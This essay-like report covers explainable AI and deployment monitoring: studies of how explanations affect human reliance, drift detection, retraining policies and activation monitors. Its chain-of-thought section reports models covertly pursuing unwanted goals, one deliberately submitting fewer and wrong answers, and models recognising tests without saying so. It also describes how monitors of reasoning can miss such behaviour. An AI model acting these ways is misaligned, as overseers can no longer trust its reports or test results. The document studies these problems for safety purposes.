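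Explanations also depend on which inputs the developer has. If the developer has only X-rays of adults, heatmaps can show how a classifier processes those but not what it would do with an infant's. An explanation may lead the developer to suspect a problem, for example if it shows that the classifier relies on the absolute size of the heart. To confirm this, the developer would still need X-rays of infants, or enough knowledge of their anatomy to predict how the classifier would go wrong.

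## Explanations and monitoring while a model is in use

If a hospital gives an infant's X-ray to a classifier trained only on adults, the hospital has an example of the new situation that the developer lacked. Software can immediately explain the classifier's output, which might help a radiologist decide whether to accept it or help the hospital's technical staff notice that the patients have changed. With language models, an automatic monitor can also read the model's internal activity while it runs. Each of these uses needs its own evidence that it works, because an explanation that persuades a radiologist may not help a monitor.

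### Deciding whether to accept an output

A good explanation would make people follow a model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. If people follow the model more often in both cases, the explanation has only made them more trusting.

On average, people make only slightly better decisions when AI advice comes with an explanation than when it does not. Haag (2026) found this in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, which combined the results of 27 articles with 7,706 participants in total. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

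An average like this doesn't show whether people became better at spotting errors. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) measured that separately in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right for 75 percent of the cars. Half the participants also saw a written explanation.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
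|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. Explanations raised accuracy by about three percentage points, but mainly because people followed the AI more often and it was usually right. Even the best group, which averaged 66.9 percent, did worse than someone would have done by following the AI every time.

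Half the participants also saw the AI's assessments based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone. This raised the rate at which they followed correct advice from 69.8 to 74.7 percent, but lowered the rate at which they overruled wrong advice from 41.9 to 35.8 percent. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not the two assessments agreed, but people took agreement as a sign that the advice was correct.

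More trust is worth less in new situations, where a model is right less often. If the AI is right with probability a, showing the separate assessments changes people's accuracy by

4.9a − 6.1(1 − a) percentage points

This is a gain of 2.2 points when the AI is right 75 percent of the time, but a loss of 1.7 points when it is right 40 percent of the time. The break-even point is about 55 percent. The calculation assumes that people would respond to the display in the same way, but they might be more suspicious of a case that looked strange.

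In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 participants predicted whether students would pass a class or whether people earned more than a certain amount, with an AI's prediction to help them. Adding written explanations from a language model did not significantly improve their accuracy over seeing the AI's prediction alone, but neutrally worded explanations made them follow the AI's predictions more. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been right. Users of real systems often don't get that feedback.

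Some studies are more favorable to explanations. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which explanations of an AI's general logic helped experts judge their own ability and then delegate tasks to the AI more effectively. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. But the review also lists that study among three with signs of over-reliance or similar biases. Explanations can therefore help people catch errors, but not reliably.

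A model's good record can make its first errors in a new situation harder to catch. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent. The experiment did not test explanations, but it shows how large a drop in accuracy they would need to prevent.

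### Confidence scores and independent judgments

People make better use of AI advice when the AI's confidence shows which answers are likely to be right. *Beyond Accuracy* (a 2025 paper, not the satellite study with the same short title) describes an experiment with 110 people and five versions of an AI. Four versions were right 66 percent of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. People's accuracy with these four ranged from 67 to 78 percent and was higher when the AI's confidence was a better guide. Each version had only 21 to 23 users, so the exact figures are uncertain. The larger problem is that confidence tends to be a worse guide on new cases, as it was for classifiers shown unfamiliar breeds of dog.

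Another option is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer, then combine the two judgments. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared this method with explained advice in 16 experimental conditions, covering 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people. Combining independent judgments was more accurate in 11 of them. For expert dermatologists, adding explanations to the advice did not improve accuracy, while combining independent judgments raised it by three percentage points. The method did worse at detecting fake hotel reviews, where people on their own were right only 51.1 percent of the time, so their judgments added little.

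*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, recommends that hospitals log the clinician's independent first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Hospitals can then count how often clinicians changed a correct decision to a wrong one after seeing the AI's result.

### Noticing that conditions have changed

A model's operator can track its accuracy directly if the true answers arrive quickly, but often they don't. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and a hospital may never learn that a patient it sent home was ill.

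Operators who don't have the true answers can still compare new inputs with old ones, often using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. If 30 percent of last year's borrowers earned less than $40,000 and 45 percent of this year's do, the gap at that income is 0.15. The statistic is the largest such gap at any income. Operators can use it to detect a change in the inputs, but not to tell whether the model now makes more mistakes. It also can't detect pure concept shift, because in that case the inputs are distributed as before and only their relationship to the true answers has changed.

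Monitoring a model's outputs can also reveal failures. Someone could probably have detected the X-ray classifier's failure at Stanford by comparing how often it flagged edema with how common edema was there, without checking individual diagnoses.

A more direct method is for experts to check a random sample of the model's outputs, but small samples are slow to reveal a change. Suppose a classifier normally gets 5 percent of X-rays wrong, and radiologists recheck 100 a month and raise an alarm if they find ten or more errors. They would raise a false alarm in about 3 percent of normal months. If the error rate doubled, they would have only about a 55 percent chance of raising the alarm in any one month.

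Explanations can help operators interpret an alarm. If the mix of borrowers' home states has changed but the model barely uses that feature, the change probably matters less than a similar change in income.

### Reliability as a trajectory

Once operators detect a change, they have to decide whether to update the model. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, studied this decision with a dataset of 1.35 million loans. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans issued before 2010 and followed it through nine years of later loans. For each year t, they recorded its AUROC, Aₜ, and its calibration error, Cₜ. They then measured how much these changed from year to year over T years:

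volatility = [1/(T − 1)] × Σ (|Aₜ − Aₜ₋₁| + |Cₜ − Cₜ₋₁|)

The researchers compared fixed schedules with a selective policy. If the inputs have changed little, the selective policy does nothing. After a moderate change, it recalibrates the model only if calibration is poor. After a severe change, it retrains the model. Retraining costs five units and recalibration one.

| Policy | Average AUROC | Average calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
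|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.0321 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.0422 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.0309 | 45 |
| Update selectively | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.0286 | 12 |

The selective policy retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice. (That should cost seven units, so the reported 12 probably includes the initial training.) It achieved more than half of the AUROC improvement of yearly retraining at about a quarter of the cost. Yearly recalibration improved average calibration but made performance less steady, perhaps because each adjustment fitted random variation in the previous year's data.

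The evidence that selective updating is steadier is weak. Rahman and Tabassum chose its thresholds after comparing 23 versions of the policy on the same nine years, which favors whichever version happened to do well. The uncertainty intervals for the policies overlap, and they are doubtful because the method used to calculate them draws years at random, which breaks up their order. The interval for the model that was never updated doesn't even contain that model's volatility.

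A steady model can also be unreliable, since one that was equally bad every year would get a perfect score of zero. The formula counts improvements as volatility too. When Rahman and Tabassum counted only changes for the worse, yearly retraining did better than selective updating.

The selective policy also depends on true answers, except for its measure of changed inputs. The simulation assumes that the outcomes of one year's loans are known in time to update the model for the next, but a real lender would still be waiting for many of them. The policy does not solve this problem for a hospital that never learns the outcome.

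### Suppressing shortcuts in individual images

Attribution maps can also guide changes to how a model processes a particular image. In the earlier OSCAR study, researchers located a shortcut by combining heatmaps from many images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) locates the shortcut in each image separately, because its position may vary between images.

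OSCAR compares the model under examination with one that predicts the shortcut and a balanced model. A region counts toward the shortcut if the first two models depart from the balanced model's ranking in the same direction. The researchers then group pictures with similar maps, weaken the examined model's internal signals from shortcut regions, and strengthen those from regions relevant to the task. Across five image datasets and two types of network, this combination generally narrowed the performance gaps between groups of images.

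A region can count toward the shortcut even if both models gave it unusually little importance, so the maps need careful reading. Like OSCAR, the method suits only a shortcut that someone already suspects, though the shortcut may now vary from picture to picture.

### What language models write about their reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, looks like an explanation of the answer. It is faithful if it describes what actually produced that answer.

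A model's written reasoning has some influence on what it does. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research of models that secretly pursue unwanted goals. A model took covert actions more often when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from its reasoning, and less often when they added such remarks. But a model's answer can also differ from its reasoning. One model listed all ten correct answers to a test in its reasoning, then submitted only five and changed two of them to wrong ones.

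A model's written reasoning can also leave things out. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic translated the model's internal activity into text and compared it with what the model wrote. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the translations indicated more than 5 percent of the time that the model recognized it was being tested. In most evaluations, the model almost never wrote this down. The comparison doesn't prove that recognizing the test affected the model's answers, since a model can contain information without using it. If it did affect them, the test results would be a poor guide to how the model behaves in deployment.

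Newer models may be harder to monitor by reading their written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Monitoring internal activity

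A monitor can read a model's internal activity instead of relying on what the model writes. The simplest kind uses a concept direction, like the one for watermarks described earlier, and raises an alarm when the model's activity points toward a property such as deception. This takes little compute, but someone has to choose the property and supply examples, so a new kind of misbehavior may not set off the alarm.

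Researchers once hoped to avoid this limitation by mapping all of a model's concepts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains why many lost confidence in this plan. Different teams produced different maps of the same model, and a component that seemed to represent "God" might also respond to unrelated text. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, the maps generally worked no better than simpler methods. Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned to more practical problems in 2025, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

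Anthropic's translations come from a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, which can describe things that nobody specified in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, which is built from two copies of the language model. One copy turns a list of internal activations into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction.

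This reward does not require the description to be true. In principle, the first copy could write "a rainy street" whenever the model was processing French, and the second could learn to reconstruct the activity perfectly from that false description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they confirmed their case studies with other methods. Still, when the activity is unlike anything in the tool's training, the description may be unreliable, like any other model output in a new situation.

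By December 2026, Anthropic's team had shifted from trying to explain models completely, which had proved difficult, to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. The team was having more success translating internal activity into text, and these tools supported monitors that the company ran on models in use. But according to Lindsey, the tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. They can still be valuable as a second one. If a monitor of written reasoning and a monitor of internal activity each missed 20 percent of problems, only 4 percent would escape both if the misses were independent, but 20 percent would if both missed the same problems.

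### Whether a model that explains itself can be trusted on new cases

An explanation can accurately describe how a model reached an answer even when the answer is wrong. This weakens the common argument that a model is safer to trust in unfamiliar situations if it can explain its answers. In infants, for example, the thymus, a gland that shrinks later in life, can make the heart look enlarged on an X-ray. A classifier trained on adults might wrongly report an enlarged heart, and a heatmap might accurately show that it relied on the wide shadow in the middle of the chest. A pediatric radiologist could recognize the mistake from the heatmap, but a doctor who rarely saw infants might find the heatmap reassuring.

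An explanation is more useful when it gives people something they can check without trusting the model. If a chatbot supports its answer with a quotation, the reader can look up the quotation. If it writes a proof in Lean, a program can check the whole argument. Most explanations of X-ray classifiers can't be checked this way, so a doctor who doubts the classifier's diagnosis of an infant needs other evidence, such as an ultrasound of the heart.
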